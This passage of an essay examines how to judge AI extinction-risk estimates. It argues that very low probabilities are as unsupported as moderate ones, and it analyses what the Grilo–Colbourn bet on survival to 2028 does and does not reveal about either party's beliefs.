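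He also points out that 2027 was only weeks away. When *AI 2027* came out, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for very advanced AI to arrive, though he grants that their median dates were later. The killing in their scenario happens in mid-2030, so a peaceful 2027 wouldn't contradict it. Even the most likely year can have a low probability. If a forecaster gave 2027 a 15% chance and spread the rest over several decades, a year without such an AI would hardly count against them.

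### The same test for very low estimates

If the argument against putting numbers on extinction risk is sound, it also rules out astronomically low numbers. There has never been a superintelligence, so no track record supports a probability of one in a trillion, and nobody has a theory that implies it. That estimate rests on the sceptic's own judgement, which is as subjective as Hubinger's.

A forecasting record is even less useful for judging a very low estimate than a moderate one. Suppose again that a series of unrelated rare events all fail to happen. After about 300 of them, the record favours a forecaster who gave each event a one-in-a-million chance over one who gave each 1%, by 20 to 1. Favouring one in a trillion over one in a million by the same margin takes about three million events. Nobody has forecast nearly that many, so nobody can have shown that they are good at telling such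 probabilities apart.

Narayanan and Kapoor say the forecasts may be vast overestimates but that we can't know, and they don't offer a tiny figure of their own. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist with a p(doom) of 15%, they wrote that this was about a thousand times too high for an optimist. An optimist's estimate would then be around 0.015%, or one in 6,700, which is far from astronomically low.

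A comparison with an alien landing seems to help the sceptic, but the evidence in the two cases differs. If someone announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would take it seriously without evidence, and most people would call the landing extremely unlikely even though they have no model of aliens. But people have watched the sky for a long time without seeing any sign of an approaching fleet, whereas companies are openly spending hundreds of billions of dollars on more capable AI, so the same default doesn't apply to AI.

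A sceptic can still argue from the burden of proof that governments shouldn't restrict AI until someone justifies a high estimate of the risk. This position is about what governments may do and doesn't depend on how large the risk is, so someone could consistently hold it and believe that the risk is 10%.

### The bet between Grilo and Colbourn

A bet can show whether people believe what they say, but someone who bets on extinction can't collect after winning, so the optimist pays first. In 2024 Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that Greg Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, to Grilo or an organisation he chooses. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo says he modelled the arrangement on an earlier bet between the economist Bryan Caplan and Yudkowsky.

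Grilo assumed that he could otherwise earn 5% a year after inflation, which over the 3.67 years of the bet would turn €10,000 into about €12,000. The bet is therefore worth taking if he expects to receive at least 60% of the €20,000. If q is the chance that everyone dies before the end of 2027, and s is the chance that Colbourn pays if they don't, he needs

(1 − q) × s ≥ 0.6

Grilo expected to receive about 90% of the money (s = 0.9), so the bet is good for him whenever q is below a third. His guess of 10^-7 a year meets that condition easily, but so does an estimate of 1% or even 30%. Taking the bet showed only that he thought extinction by 2028 was less likely than one in three. Nearly everyone in the tournament would have said the same about extinction by 2100.

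The bet doesn't reveal much about Colbourn's beliefs either. Repaying double after 3.67 years is like borrowing at 21% a year above inflation, and several readers told him to take out an ordinary loan instead. He replied that he had no stable income and couldn't get a bank loan. He also said that he mainly wanted to show publicly that he was serious, and that €10,000 for PauseAI now was worth far more to him than €20,000 in 2028. Someone with those priorities might accept the terms even if they thought disaster was fairly unlikely. One reader objected that people who make such bets for publicity mislead others about what they believe.

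A bet like this couldn't measure a tiny probability even on better terms. At 10^-7 a year, the chance of extinction reduces the expected value of the €20,000 by less than one cent, while a one-percentage-point change in the chance that Colbourn doesn't pay is worth about €200. Readers worried about nonpayment because a person who expects the world to end has little reason to save for the repayment, and Colbourn had heard that a contract securing the debt against a house might not be enforceable. Doubts about payment, inflation and interest rates therefore outweigh any difference between a chance of one in a million and one in a trillion.

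The bet still has a year to run. If everyone survives, the outcome will favour Grilo's estimate by two to one over a 50% chance of extinction, but by only 1.01 to one over a 1% chance.
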